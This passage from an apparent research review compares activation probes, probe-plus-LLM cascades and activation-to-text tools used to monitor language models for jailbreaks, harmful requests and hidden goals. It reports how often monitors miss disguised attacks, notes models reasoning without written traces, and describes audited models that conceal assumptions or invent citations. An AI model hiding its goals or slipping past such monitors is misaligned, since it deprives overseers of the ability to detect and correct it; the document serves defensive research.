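The two linear probes use the same training method and differ only in how they combine the token scores afterwards. Changing this rule reduced the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%, but also caused many more false alarms. The attention probe is non-linear, yet it missed most of the long attacks. So for long inputs, the rule for combining token scores matters far more than whether the probe is linear at each token.

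Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took about 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. The windowed probe did nearly as well without training on long prompts.

None of these classifiers is reliable against determined attackers. The windowed probe missed 2.4% of prompts that used known jailbreaks and 42.5% of harmful requests that another model had disguised. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7% of the first group and 20.7% of the second. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

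### Passing uncertain cases to a costlier check

Developers can accept a weaker probe if a better monitor checks the doubtful cases. In the Gemini team's cascade, the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high and passes everything in between to a language model. This cascade adds a second model that reads the text, whereas the polynomial cascade adds terms to a single probe. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, though the uncertainty ranges of most options overlap.

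McKenzie and colleagues found similar benefits for high-stakes conversations. A cascade that sent 40% of cases to a fine-tuned Llama 8B did as well as running that model on every case. Combining the probe with a language model also helped when the language model was the weaker of the two, which suggests that they make different mistakes. For example, the probe wrongly flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not the same message without the word "emergency".

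Their rule for choosing which cases to pass to the expensive model may not suit real traffic. It selects the cases nearest the median score, and half of the conversations in their test sets were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the classes. If only 1% of conversations were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary ones, and the rule would pass those on instead. Fixed thresholds, like the Gemini team's, avoid this problem.

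Attention probes did only slightly better than averaging in this study, and only once they had about 100 training examples. The advantage was probably small because the stakes of a conversation usually depend on much of its text. Adding labelled examples from the new setting helped more, and made the probes outperform a prompted Llama 70B. McKenzie and colleagues still warn against relying on one probe for critical safety decisions.

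Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ gives its linear probe the same limited role. The system flags a very small share of production traffic, which suggests that false alarms are rare but doesn't show how many harmful exchanges the system misses.

### Monitors that translate activations into text

Anthropic is also working on monitors that aren't limited to a fixed label. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explains that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may catch less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are now based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

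One such tool is the natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to audit Claude Opus 4.6. It consists of two copies of the monitored model, one that learns to describe an activation in words and another that learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and needs no labels, so the description can mention a combination of features that nobody thought to train a probe for. But training does not directly reward true descriptions, and running a copy of the monitored model takes far more compute than the weighted sum a linear probe calculates.

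Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a related tool, an activation oracle, on the eight models with hidden goals. The oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and they asked it whether the assistant had responded truthfully. Its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the linear ensemble, though the oracle read all 64 layers at every token. The oracle did much better than the ensemble on the two models that conceal what they assume about the user's gender, scoring 0.99 and 0.98 compared with 0.90 and 0.76. Both scored 0.89 on the model that invents citations.
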